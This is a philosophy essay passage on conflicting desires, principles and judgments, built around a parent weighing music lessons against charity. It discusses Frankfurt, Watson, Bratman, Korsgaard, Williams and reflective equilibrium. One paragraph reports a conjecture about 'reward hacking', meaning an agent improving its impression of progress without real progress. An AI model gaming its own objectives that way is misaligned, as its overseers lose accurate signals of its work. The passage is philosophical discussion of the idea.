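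One study in Iszard's review also bears on whether conflicting ends defeat each other. People with more conflict overall attained fewer of their goals (a correlation of −0.27), but among individual goals, the more conflicted ones were barely less successful (−0.05). If conflict itself blocked progress, we would expect the more conflicted goals to do noticeably worse. Perhaps people who are short of time, money or energy report more conflict and also get less done.

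All this research is about goals that conflict, either because of the circumstances or because they could never both be achieved. The studies of ambivalence are closer to the case of someone who has a desire they would rather not have. But they didn't ask participants whether a moral principle fitted a judgment about a case, so they give Nadia no reason to think that the clash between her principle and her verdict is bad for her.

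### Is there a reason to be coherent as such?

Suppose Nadia's conflict does her no harm. She has paid for the lessons, sleeps well and never trades with her colleague. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny doubted that a person has any reason to be coherent as such, apart from her reasons for particular attitudes.

His doubt is easiest to see with ends and means. If Nadia intends to give a tenth of her income to a charity but has not resolved to set up the payment, she may have an excellent reason to set it up, because sick people need treatment. If the charity turns out to be a fraud, she has an excellent reason to drop the intention. Either way, facts about the charity settle what she should do. It would be strange to add that she also has a reason to set up the payment because doing so would make her attitudes fit together. This would be especially strange if the charity is a fraud,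 since her foolish intention would then have given her a reason to waste her money.

Defenders of coherence can reply that it only requires Nadia to take the means or give up the end, without favouring either. But then she still has to choose by weighing her reasons for and against giving, which again raises Kolodny's question of what the requirement adds. One answer is that incoherence is a reliable sign of some other mistake. If Nadia holds a principle, a factual belief and a verdict that cannot all be true, she knows that at least one is false, even if she doesn't yet know which. I think this is a good reason to investigate a clash between a principle and a judgment. It is a much weaker reason to remove the clash by whatever change is easiest, because she might discard a true belief and keep a false one.

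Kolodny's challenge therefore matters most when a person intends an end but not the means to it, holds principles that clash with their judgments, or makes choices that together violate an axiom of rational choice. When desires conflict only because the facts prevent them from all being satisfied, the incoherence is not even a sign of a mistake.

In *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self* (2011), Patricia Marino disputes the suggestion, which she finds in Frankfurt and Charles Taylor, that it is irrational or self-undermining to hold inconsistent values, meaning attitudes a person endorses rather than mere urges. Her argument builds on her claim in *On essentially conflicting desires* that essential conflicts are no worse than contingent ones. Everyone accepts that a person may reasonably value both her work and her family even if she has too little time for both and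 must leave something she values undone. If the two values could not both be fulfilled in any possible world, she would still have to make the same kind of choice. It is hard to find anything further wrong in the second case that would make it irrational.

This is persuasive about essential and contingent conflicts if the person endorses both sides. It is less persuasive for an addict who craves a drug and wishes he didn't, since he does not value what he craves. It also does not help with contradictory beliefs. If Nadia accepts a strict duty to send spare money wherever it relieves the most suffering, she cannot excuse her verdict on the lessons by saying that she values both.

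Other philosophers think ambivalence can be useful. Resolving a conflict between desires is no improvement if the desire that wins is a terrible one. In *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, Ventham and Coninx argue that when someone is thinking of ending their life, fostering ambivalence can sometimes make an intervention more effective than trying to eliminate it would.

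In 2026 *Irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking* proposed a different benefit, that conflicting preferences may keep an agent from gaming its own goals. This is so far only a conjecture. An agent has to judge its progress toward a goal by its own impression, and it could improve that impression without making any progress. In the essay's example, Alice wants to be successful but avoids applying to a prestigious university because a rejection would make her feel like a failure. She also wants a friend to think well of her, and guilt at looking timid pushes her to apply, which makes real success more likely.

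A reader objected that people often do deceive themselves in this way, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing. The author agreed with the first point and said the puzzle was why people don't do it to the point of destroying themselves. The example also supports a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. Alice could both feel successful and have her friend's good opinion, so her two goals conflict only because of her circumstances. At most, the example shows that having more than one goal can help. It doesn't support circular choices or contradictory beliefs.

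### When the losing value remains

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams argued that moral conflicts are like conflicts between desires, and that philosophers had wrongly modelled them on conflicts between beliefs. If Nadia believes that the lesson is on Tuesday and also that it is on Wednesday, and the teacher tells her it is on Wednesday, she stops believing it is on Tuesday. But if she wants both to go to a concert and to stay at home, she may go and still wish she were at home. Williams held that a person can likewise do what she judges best and regret the claim she did not meet, and that her regret shows she hasn't given that claim up.

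If Nadia learned in December that the medical charity had never treated anybody, her regret would turn to relief, because she would have left no claim unmet. As things are, she thinks she was right to buy the lessons and that a stranger went without something he needed.

Williams also saw that the charge of contradiction depends on a logical principle. Suppose Nadia ought to pay for the lessons and ought to pay for the treatment, but can't afford both. If a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, then Nadia ought to pay for both. But if nobody is obliged to do the impossible, it is false that she ought to pay for both, which contradicts the first conclusion. Williams rejected the step from "ought to do each" to "ought to do both". Without that step, the two obligations conflict in the way two desires do, and it can be true that she has both.

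Philippa Foot replied that feelings are poor evidence about obligations. She observed that people may feel guilty about giving away a dead person's possessions without believing that they did anything wrong. Nadia might feel bad about the stranger only because the appeal had a photograph on it. Foot's point is correct, but Williams's argument requires only that such regret is sometimes reasonable, and it often seems to be. A parent who missed a child's birthday to attend to an emergency and felt no regret would seem to have misunderstood something.

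Regret can also affect what the person does next. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a sequel to the essay about Alice, describes a vegan called Bob whose family has cooked him chicken for Christmas dinner. If he eats it, he may feel guilty and give money to an animal charity. If he refuses, he may make an extra effort to show his family that he is grateful. In both cases, the value he acted against still affects what he does, which it could not do if he had discarded it.

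Williams's account applies to values that conflict because of the facts. It also applies to essential conflicts, since one can regret a loss that was unavoidable in every possible world, and to principles that give a reason without settling what one should do. It does not justify believing both that an act was wrong, all things considered, and that it was right.

Nadia still has to do something with the money. Levi's method in *Hard Choices: Decision Making under Unresolved Conflict* (1986) lets her choose without resolving her conflict, by ruling out options that are not best under any weighting. If she lets her promise settle the choice between the lessons and the donation, she has not decided whether devotion or relief matters more, and she may reconsider that question next year.

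Levi's approach lets a person change her choice when an option she didn't choose is removed, which stricter theories forbid. With all three options available, Nadia rules out splitting the money and chooses the lessons. Suppose the charity will then accept only half the money. The split scores 5 for devotion and 5 for relief, while the lessons score 9 and 1, so the split is now the better option whenever the weight on devotion is below 0.5, and she can't rule it out. Half a year of lessons would also keep her promise, and if she then chooses by her taste for compromise, she splits the money.

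Removing an option she was not going to take has changed her choice. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but on Levi's theory it may not be irrational. London and Mohseni note that choices can be rational by Levi's standard without fitting any utility function. Levi's account therefore challenges the claim that violating a choice axiom is always a fault. It also gives a person who has no rate of exchange between her values a way to choose without inventing one.

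She does need to be careful when she makes a sequence of choices. If she thinks neither the lessons nor the donation is better, she might swap the lessons for the donation, and then swap the donation for the same lessons at £5 more. She would end up plainly worse off than she started, though she never took an option she thought worse than the one she was giving up. She can prevent this by remembering what she has already turned down, which demands much less of her than settling how her values compare.

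### Whole outlooks, and two ways of thinking

Levi's method requires Nadia to set her values side by side and consider different weightings of them. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that this is impossible for some conflicts, which she calls intrinsic. An intrinsic conflict is between two whole ways of seeing what matters, each of which includes a view of the other. A person can weigh two desires from a single point of view, but someone in an intrinsic conflict has two points of view and no third from which to compare them.

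Nadia's conflict might be of this kind. When she thinks as a devoted parent, a mother who considers the claims of every sick stranger before buying her daughter a cello book already seems a little cold. When she thinks as someone for whom all suffering counts equally, the special pull of her own child looks like a bias she ought to correct. To weigh these outlooks against each other, she needs a standard, and parental devotion and equal concern provide different ones.

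Callard thinks a person can't settle such a conflict by deliberating and then taking a side, though she may gradually move from one outlook to the other. This applies to some conflicts between broad ends, and to some cases in which a person disowns a desire, since she may be disowning it from within one of the two outlooks. I doubt it applies to most conflicts. Many parents give to charity each month and spend the rest at home without feeling that their whole outlook has changed. If Nadia can say what loss to her daughter would be too small to justify leaving the stranger ill, she is already comparing the two from a point of view that takes in both.

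Hare believed a person could keep both outlooks by using them for different tasks. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he distinguished intuitive thinking, which applies simple everyday rules, from critical thinking, which chooses the rules and deals with cases where they clash. Hare's levels are ways of thinking, not degrees of abstraction, generality or order. For Hare, critical thinking is utilitarian and gives everyone's preferences equal weight. But a person who tried to do it all day would run out of time, lack information and favour herself without noticing. She does better to absorb good rules, feel strongly about them, and save critical thinking for calm moments and hard cases.

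One of Hare's examples is close to Nadia's. He suggested that if mothers cared equally for all the children in the world, children would probably be less well looked after than they are now. There is therefore an impartial reason for mothers to care more about their own children. On this view, Nadia's principle does not conflict with her devotion, because the principle explains why she should be devoted, and she can buy the lessons without thinking about the principle.

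This is a direct attempt to remove a clash between a principle and a judgment about a case, though it may not preserve the judgment. The best rule for parents might be to make sure their own children are safe, loved and educated, and to be more generous to strangers with whatever remains. Hare's method could easily justify Nadia's devotion and still imply that she should cancel the cello.

Williams objected that one mind can't keep the two ways of thinking apart. When Nadia is being a devoted parent, she sees that her daughter matters, not that her own devotion is a useful disposition. Suppose she concludes in a calm moment that her devotion is justified only because devoted parents produce good results on the whole. She will still believe this when she is with her daughter, and it will change how she regards her unless she somehow forgets it. Williams thought that Hare's account of one person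 described two, one who has the feelings and another who manages them from outside.

Hare answered that he did his own moral thinking in this way, and that experience teaches a person when to switch. Psychological models of goals give him some support. In Carver and Scheier's hierarchy, a person can attend to a narrow goal for months without checking it against a broader one, as Nadia did between September and December. But she did this by not thinking about the principle at all. Hare's account requires her to know what the principle implies while still feeling that her daughter comes first for her daughter's own sake.

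## Does endorsing a desire on reflection give it authority over the others?

Hare tried to settle conflicts like Nadia's by giving one way of thinking authority over another. Harry Frankfurt began from the more familiar fact that people side with some of their desires against others. A man who wants a cigarette may hate wanting it. If he smokes it anyway, he has in one sense done what he wanted, but he may feel defeated.

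Frankfurt thought that when a person sides with one desire against a craving, that desire has an authority the craving lacks. This could mean that the desire reflects what he really wants, or that he has good reason to follow it. These are different, since a person can really want something worthless. Frankfurt was mainly explaining what it is to really want something. Anyone who hopes to resolve a conflict of values by reflection also needs to know which desire there is good reason to follow.

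### Three addicts

Frankfurt set out his account in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson reprinted with his own reply in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug himself so that he can understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and might sensibly put it out of his own reach first, so he has no second-order volition in favour of it.

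The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. He tries everything he can think of to resist, but takes the drug every time. According to Frankfurt, the addict makes the desire to refrain more truly his own by siding with it, and withdraws himself from the desire for the drug. That is why he can say that he takes the drug against his will, even though he is the one who craves it.

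Another addict has the same craving, and perhaps the same urge to refrain, but doesn't care which prevails. Frankfurt calls him a wanton. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants this desire to move him to act. Frankfurt classes animals and small children as wantons and says wantons are not persons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that an adult with no second-order volitions would surely still be a person, and Frankfurt admits that his usage is somewhat arbitrary.

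The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But he also wants it to move him, so Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for taking it.

Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts have equally irresistible cravings, and both take the drug. They differ in their second-order volitions, that is, in which desire each wants to act on. For Frankfurt, this difference determines whether the craving is the addict's own, regardless of whether the drug is good for him. A second-order volition is only a preference, and Frankfurt allows that a person may form one capriciously, without considering morality.

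### Why should a higher desire count for more?

Gary Watson pointed out in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so when two desires conflict, adding a third about them is "just to increase the number of contenders".

Nadia is ashamed of wanting her daughter to outplay the neighbours' children. Suppose she wants to be rid of this desire but, having grown up in a competitive family, also half wishes she were fiercer on her daughter's behalf. These two desires conflict, and because both are second-order, she can't choose between them by their level. She could form a third-order desire in favour of one, but then she could ask why that desire should count, and so on without end.

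Watson's objection is therefore a dilemma. Either the higher desire has authority simply because it is higher, which seems arbitrary, or it gets its authority from a still higher desire, which starts a regress. Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971, writing that the series has no limit in theory and that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep a person from forming ever higher desires. But if Nadia stops because she is tired, the desire she stops at has no more authority than the one before it.

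### Frankfurt's replies

Frankfurt's first answer was that a person can stop going to higher levels of desire by making a decisive commitment. Someone who wants, without reservation, to act on his desire to concentrate on his work has left no room for doubts at any higher level. Frankfurt said that such a commitment "resounds" through all the levels above. Watson thought this either lame or an admission of defeat. If being decisive just means refusing to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. If commitment is what gives a desire its authority, a person could commit herself directly to an act, such as paying the music teacher, and the explanation would not need second-order desires. Watson seems right about this first answer, because we learn little from it except that the person has stopped questioning his desires.

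In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" (Peeters 2016, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). He now compared making such a commitment to checking a sum. Suppose Nadia works out that 38 lessons at £25 will cost £950, then recalculates and gets the same figure. She could go on checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary, because she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person who reflects on her desires may reach a point where she finds no conflict or doubt and expects none, and she can then decide which desire to make her own.

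This is better because it gives her a reason to stop. But Nadia expects further calculations to agree because £950 is the right answer and she can multiply, and there may be no right answers about what is worth wanting. If there are, reflection may lead her to them, and a desire that survives it gets its authority from being worth having. If there aren't, her confidence is only a prediction that she won't change her mind, and a stubborn person could predict that about almost anything.

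A decision can also go wrong because a person doesn't fully realise she has made it, or later finds that she doesn't support it. Frankfurt came to accept this, according to Rostbøll's *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004), and in "The Faintest Passion" (1992) he replaced decision with satisfaction. On this version, a higher-order desire settles what a person really wants if she is wholehearted about it, meaning that she is undivided at that level and has no interest in changing her condition. She need not think her condition is the best available, and she may not care even if she knows she could improve it without giving anything up.

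Satisfaction stops the regress because it is only the absence of any inclination to change, not another desire or decision that would need endorsing. Rostbøll argues that this solution gives up too much, because someone who just finds herself content with her desires, and does nothing about them, looks very like the wanton. Frankfurt tried to distinguish the two by requiring that the person's lack of interest in change come from understanding and evaluating her own state. But evaluating seems to involve taking a stance, and that stance could also need endorsing.

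Frankfurt can probably escape this dilemma, because a person can reflect on a desire and be satisfied with it without forming a further attitude that itself needs approval. Similarly, a tenant may read a lease carefully and find nothing she wants to change. But the lease may still be a bad one, and being satisfied with a desire ends the series of questions without showing that the desire should take priority over the others.

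Frankfurt weakened the requirement further in his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005). On this account, a person identifies with a desire when she willingly accepts it as her own, even in "weary resignation". According to later MIT OpenCourseWare notes, this is acceptance rather than approval, and a person can identify with a desire she thinks trivial. Frankfurt's own example is an idle inclination to flick away a crumb.

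Frankfurt calls the desires that a person refuses to accept "outlaws." He imagines finding in himself a sudden desire to kill the son he loves. Many philosophers would say that this desire gives him some reason to do it, though much stronger reasons outweigh it. Frankfurt says it gives him no reason at all, because killing his son is not among his goals. His claim is hard to dispute, and it gives reflection a kind of authority, since a person can refuse to consider a desire at all when she deliberates.

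But on Frankfurt's account, accepting a desire only gives it some place in the person's order of priorities, "however inferior". If she accepts two conflicting desires, she still has to decide which comes first, because accepting them both doesn't settle their order.

David Velleman compared Frankfurt's remedy of disowning a desire to the illness of one of Freud's patients, who both loved and hated his father. According to Peeters's account of the comparison, the patient acknowledged only the love, and because he kept the two emotions apart, neither could soften the other and both continued to affect him. Velleman thought that people who disown a motive are often only imagining themselves without it. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, whereas someone can disown a desire she sees clearly. This answers the charge that disowning is repression, but it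 doesn't show that disowning a desire makes it any less a part of her.

Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, press this last point with the example of an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire to drink not to move her. That desire may still be so central to her that she could not honestly disown it. They suggest that a person's stable desires are the ones that characterise her, whether or not she likes them. They allow that Frankfurt may still have explained which desires a person *willingly* owns.

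### Judgments, policies and identities

If a higher desire needs something else to give it authority, the obvious candidate is a judgment that its object is good. Watson defended this view against Frankfurt. He distinguishes valuing something from merely desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good about doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as those of a good and defensible life. Together with her factual beliefs, they yield judgments about what to do, all things considered.

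Watson also thinks that Frankfurt has the order backwards. People usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires to act on, and sometimes they settle on an action they had no desire to take until then. If Nadia decides that a donation is the best use of her bonus, her reasons for donating are also reasons to want her desire to donate to prevail. Her second-order volition comes from a judgment about the bonus and the charity rather than about herself.

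This stops the regress. Asking whether to stand by her judgment that donating is best doesn't take Nadia to a higher level, because she is just asking again whether donating is best. Watson adds that a person can reject some of her values only by relying on others. If she gave them all up at once, she would have no point of view from which to judge anything. This shows that she must have some values, but not that her values are good.

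But people often stand behind acts they don't judge best. Someone who stays up until three to finish a jigsaw, while thinking she would do better to go to bed, may not feel estranged from what she is doing. Watson conceded in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987) that a person can fully embrace a course of action without thinking it best. Frankfurt similarly objects that people recognise many things as valuable but reasonably take no interest in them, because those things don't fit into their lives.

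A defender of Watson can answer Frankfurt's complaint by distinguishing what is valuable from what this person should do. Nadia can think that the cello and the violin are equally worthwhile and still judge that she should pay for the cello, because her daughter plays it. This distinction accounts less easily for the jigsaw case. A person usually does wholeheartedly what she judges best, but judging something best is different from doing it wholeheartedly.

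Michael Bratman looks for this authority in the way people organise their lives. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from three features of adults: they reflect on their motives, they form plans and policies in advance, and they see themselves as agents who persist through time and complete long projects. Bratman agrees with Watson that a hierarchy made only of desires would give none of them special authority. He therefore replaces Frankfurt's second-order volitions with "self-governing policies", which are general intentions about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do. Nadia might have a policy of first setting aside a twentieth of her salary, then giving her daughter's education more weight than strangers' needs when deciding how to use the rest.

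A review of Bratman's essay collection *Structures of Agency* explains why he thinks policies have a better claim than desires to speak for a person. On a view that goes back to John Locke, someone is the same person over time because of psychological connections between her earlier and later selves. When Nadia intends to pay the teacher in April, her intention refers to the person who will pay, much as her memory of last April refers to the person who paid then. A desire for a warm spring doesn't link her to her later self in this way. Because policies do so much to connect a person's earlier and later selves, Bratman concludes that a person is in control when her policies control her desires.

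Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that a policy alone can make a desire a person's own. They ask whether she could have a policy of treating a desire as a source of reasons while believing that it isn't one. If she could, it is hard to see why the policy should make the desire hers in any important sense. If she couldn't, then having the policy amounts to making the judgment that Watson asked for, and Bratman has not offered an alternative.

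Bratman can reply that a person's policies and judgments normally agree, and that something has gone wrong when they don't, but that judgments often leave a choice open. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young Frenchman who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. He might have found no answer about which was better and still needed to give one of them more weight from then on. Similarly, if Nadia has no way to measure devotion against relief, she can adopt a policy about how to weigh them without claiming to have discovered the right one.

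The reply is weaker when the person's judgment already favors the other side. The review of *Structures of Agency* describes a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children matters more than that of her own child, but has a policy of giving her own child's welfare more weight. The review raises the question of why that policy isn't irrational, given her belief. She might say that the belief is about what matters more in the world, while the policy is about what she should do as this child's parent. That seems a good answer, but it supports the policy with a judgment about what parents have reason to do, and the policy's long history in her life could not support it in that way.

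In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that when a person steps back from a desire and asks whether it is really a reason to act, she answers by consulting her practical identity. Urrutia (2010), in *The Despotic Fragment*, quotes Korsgaard as calling this identity "a description under which you value yourself". A person may value herself as a friend, a doctor or a member of a religion. If Nadia wants to skip her daughter's concert for a drink with colleagues, she can ask whether she could do that and still be the mother she values being. If not, Korsgaard says, she has an obligation to go to the concert.

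But Nadia could then ask why she should keep that identity. Korsgaard replies that a reflective creature needs some practical identity to have any reasons, so anyone who acts for reasons already values being human. She then argues that a person who values her own humanity must value everyone else's too. In comments printed with Korsgaard's lectures, G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could pass the test of identity by living up to a code of strength and honour, and would then be obliged to commit murder. Korsgaard accepted that such a man has a real obligation to keep his code, but said he has a deeper one to give up being a Mafioso, which he would find if he reflected far enough.

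Korsgaard's reply requires the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's, and many philosophers reject that step. If the reply succeeds, the Mafioso's way of life is wrong because his victims matter, however warmly he endorses it. Urrutia objects more broadly that both Frankfurt and Korsgaard privilege reflection without justification. The picture a person forms of herself in reflection leaves out much of how she acts, and it may estrange her from motives she would happily endorse in other circumstances.

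### When someone else produced the endorsement

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state conditions people from before birth to love the work and rank it has assigned them. In his 1982 introduction, Watson asked whether such people might have second-order volitions that successfully govern what they do. Nothing in Frankfurt's account rules this out, since they want what they want to want and are satisfied. Watson admitted that the problem applies equally to his own view, because whoever can implant a desire about desires can presumably also implant a judgment about the good life.

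Frankfurt accepted the consequence. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he supposed that someone had deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He thought the addict and the person who addicted him might both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment are each fully responsible for turning it on. In his lectures, he said that a person takes responsibility for her character by identifying with parts of it, however she came to have them. Everyone's desires have causes that stretch back before their birth, and he saw no reason why such causes couldn't produce a person who has the will she wants.

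This is easier to accept about a taste for the cello than about the effects of oppression. Suppose Nadia's grandmother grew up learning that a decent woman wants nothing for herself. She longed to study, but she was ashamed of the longing and wholeheartedly wished it would go away. On Frankfurt's account, her desire to study was not truly her own, and she really wanted to be rid of it.

The other accounts do only a little better. Watson points out that a feeling can outlast any judgment behind it, as when someone still recoils from divorce but no longer sees any justification for staying married. He would not count such a feeling as one of the person's values. But the grandmother's upbringing shaped her judgment too, and she would have defended that judgment in her calmest moments. She also had a lifelong policy of putting her own wishes last, and valued herself as a dutiful wife. Korsgaard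 could make the plausible criticism that this identity failed to respect the grandmother's own humanity, but the grandmother would not have endorsed it.

One repair is to add conditions on how a person comes to endorse a desire. Rostbøll takes five from the philosopher Richard Double: the person must know her own mind, be willing to criticise her desires, be intelligent enough to do it, have the power to act on what she concludes, and be a single agent throughout. These conditions help with the case of the willing addict. He may believe that he takes the drug because he approves of it, when he came to approve of it because he couldn't stop. In that case he lacks self-knowledge, and he is judging his addiction by an attitude that the addiction produced.

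The conditions help less with the grandmother, who may have known where she learned her views and felt lucky to have learned them. John Christman proposed asking whether a person would reject an attitude if she attended to how she acquired it, but thorough conditioning could also determine her answer. An outside origin also isn't enough to disqualify an attitude. Nadia may have learned from a persuasive teacher when she was nine that everyone's suffering counts equally, and we wouldn't call that belief implanted.

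It seems to matter more whether the person could still give up the attitude if she met good reasons against it. Nadia could probably change her mind about suffering. Frankfurt may be right that the grandmother's wish was her own, and that she would have been sincere in saying so. But her history undermines the assumption that she had good reason to follow the wish.

### When the lower desire is the better one

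In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim, who has escaped from slavery, travel down the Mississippi on a raft. Huck believes he is stealing from Jim's owner, who never did Huck any harm. His conscience troubles him so much that he paddles off to report Jim, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it and tells them the man on his raft is white. Afterwards he thinks he did wrong because he was too weak to do right.

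Jonathan Bennett brought the scene into moral philosophy with "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974). He read it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which Huck has arguments for turning Jim in and only feelings against it. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gives the feelings more credit. In her view, Huck helps Jim because he has come to see on the raft that Jim is a person like himself. Jim's being a person is also what makes helping him right, so Huck acts for a good reason, even though he could not have stated it as a reason.

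If endorsement gave a desire authority, in the sense of good reason to follow it, Huck should have turned Jim in. He wants his conscience to move him, so on Frankfurt's account his sympathy overpowers him much as the craving overpowers the unwilling addict. If asked in a calm moment how a decent boy should live, Huck would say that a decent boy returns other people's property. Watson could try to dismiss this as mere upbringing, like the lingering horror of divorce, but Huck thinks it is justified. Nor does Huck have a policy of giving weight to Jim's freedom, since he resolves only to do whatever comes handiest from then on. Korsgaard has a stronger reply, because Huck is also Jim's friend, and on her view Jim's humanity gives him a claim on Huck. But that shows only what Huck should have concluded, and his actual reflection led him to the opposite conclusion.

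Huck thinks about the question for a long time, although there is some truth in the objection that he only repeats what adults have told him and never really reflects. It would be circular to say that he can't have reflected properly because he reached the wrong answer.

Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter that would return Jim to slavery, remembers Jim's kindness, and tears it up with the words "All right, then, I'll go to hell". He has now taken Jim's side and given up trying to reform, but he still believes that helping Jim is wicked. On Watson's 1975 account, helping Jim is still contrary to Huck's values. On Frankfurt's later account, it is now what Huck really wants, because he accepts the desire even though he doesn't approve of it. Frankfurt seems closer to the truth about Huck. But Jim had the same claim to freedom in both scenes, so although endorsing the desire to help changed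 Huck's relation to it, it didn't strengthen the case for helping.

The story doesn't show that feelings have authority over principles either. A juror who likes a charming fraudster should probably still follow the evidence. Bennett thought people need principles partly because their sympathies can fail them. Readers know that Huck's sympathy is the better guide only because they already know slavery is wrong. Huck could not have learned that by checking which of his motives he endorsed.

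### Nadia's wish

If Nadia wants to be more moved by strangers' need only so that she will be less cold, her wish implies nothing about how she should use her money. But if she wants her concern for strangers to determine her actions more often, she has a second-order volition. She might think this volition gives that concern the authority to override her devotion to her daughter.

On Frankfurt's account, the desire would have that kind of authority only over desires Nadia refuses to accept. She may disown her urge to see her daughter thoroughly outdo the neighbours' children, but she doesn't disown her love for her daughter. Frankfurt holds that parents' love for their children doesn't depend on finding them exceptionally valuable, and that the love itself creates reasons. Nadia can therefore admit that the sick stranger matters as much as her daughter without loving her daughter any less.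 She accepts both concerns and still has to decide how much each one counts.

Watson would ask what Nadia thinks is worth doing. She thinks that paying for the lessons was right, and as long as she thinks so, her wish has no authority over that payment. It could still have some authority over the family holiday, which she finds harder to defend. Bratman would ask whether she has turned the wish into a policy. If she feels it each December when the charity's appeal comes and has lost it by February, it does little to organise her life. Sayre-McCord and Smith would probably say that such a fragile desire is hardly characteristic of her, whereas her devotion plainly is. If she sets up a monthly payment and plans around it, she has given the concern a settled place in her life, though she chose the amount and could have chosen another. Korsgaard would remind her that she is a mother and also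 one human being among others, and Nadia values herself under both descriptions.

She should also consider where the wish came from. Suppose she discovers that the charity tested forty versions of its letter to find the one that made parents feel guiltiest. That would give her good reason to distrust her guilt, but it wouldn't change how ill the stranger is. To decide whether she ought to care more, she has to consider the stranger's illness, what her money could do about it, and what her daughter would lose. Huck's example gives her a reason to take her feelings seriously as she does, including any pity that her confidence about the lessons has suppressed.

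If she thinks it over and tells her friend that she endorses her concern for strangers, he learns that he can mention the charity in front of her and expect her to take it as help. Her endorsement doesn't show that the concern is a good one, since people endorse their prejudices just as firmly. It also doesn't help her answer his question about whether a duty to relieve the most suffering fits with her verdict on the lessons.

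## How does reflective equilibrium bring principles and judgments into agreement?

If Nadia accepts a strict duty to relieve the most suffering, she has to give something up, because that duty conflicts with her judgment about the lessons. The usual way to decide what to give up is reflective equilibrium, in which she revises her principles and judgments until they agree.

### From rules of inference to rules of justice

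Rawls named the method, but *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) traces the idea to Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman asked how anyone could justify a rule of inference. He answered that people amend a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to draw, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend.

Suppose someone believes that if it rained last night the street will be wet, sees that the street is wet, and concludes that it rained. Her rule seems to be that "if A, then B" and "B" together give "A". But the same rule would let her infer "Nadia is in Paris" from "if Nadia is in Paris, she is in France" and "Nadia is in France". She won't accept that inference, so she gives up the rule. She then sees that her conclusion about the rain doesn't follow either, since somebody may have washed the street. Goodman admitted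 that using rules and judgments to correct each other in this way was circular, but thought it was the only justification that rules of inference could have, or needed.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls applied the same procedure to principles of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in both uses a rule or a particular judgment is justified if it coheres with the rest of a person's beliefs on the subject, after she has revised those beliefs where needed.

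Rawls remarked that people hold considered judgments at every level of generality, so generality does not separate principles from judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them by their role. A judgment is something the person actually thinks, while a principle is a candidate for representing what she thinks. "Everyone's suffering counts equally" can be both, because Nadia believes it and could also try to derive her other judgments from it.

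So neither Nadia's principle nor her verdict on the lessons automatically overrides the other. She can't dismiss the verdict just because it concerns only one purchase, and she can't treat it as a fact that any principle must fit. In the index to *Political Liberalism*, Rawls defined reflective equilibrium without mentioning principles, as the state in which a person's judgments at all levels of generality are in line with one another. By that definition, someone who distrusts moral theories could reach equilibrium by holding many modest judgments that don't conflict.

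### Which judgments count at the start?

Rawls restricted which judgments enter the process. The person making them must be informed, calm and without a stake in the answer, and she may discard any judgment she makes hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that hesitant judgments will probably be rejected during reflection anyway, so there is no need to remove them in advance. Removing them can also do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right views who feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. If he has to discard whatever he is unsure of, he loses the judgments that might have changed his mind. Nadia would similarly have to ignore her uneasy sense that the family holiday is hard to defend.

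Some philosophers also want to exclude judgments that rest on factual mistakes or logical inconsistency, or, more strictly, to exclude all unjustified beliefs. Most defenders of the method reject this because they think reflection itself should determine which beliefs are justified. Nadia's case supports their view about inconsistency, because if she had to remove every inconsistency before starting, she would have to resolve her conflict before using the method meant to resolve it. There seems to be less reason to object to correcting plain factual errors first, such as a false belief that the medical charity is a fraud.

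David Lewis would have allowed all of a person's opinions into reflective equilibrium. He thought intuitions and philosophical theories were just opinions, some held more firmly than others, and that a philosopher's task was to bring them into equilibrium.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

A person reaches a narrow reflective equilibrium by finding principles that match the judgments she started with and changing those judgments only slightly. Nadia could quickly reach one by concluding that everyone's suffering counts equally except where her daughter's education is concerned. This principle fits what she already thought but gives her no reason to go on thinking it.

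Rawls and Daniels endorsed wide equilibrium and described the narrow kind mainly as a contrast to it. To reach a wide equilibrium, Nadia would also have to consider principles she doesn't hold and the arguments for and against them. She might read a utilitarian on parental duty, think through cases like the trolley problem, and ask whether Hare is right that there are impartial reasons for parents to favor their own children.

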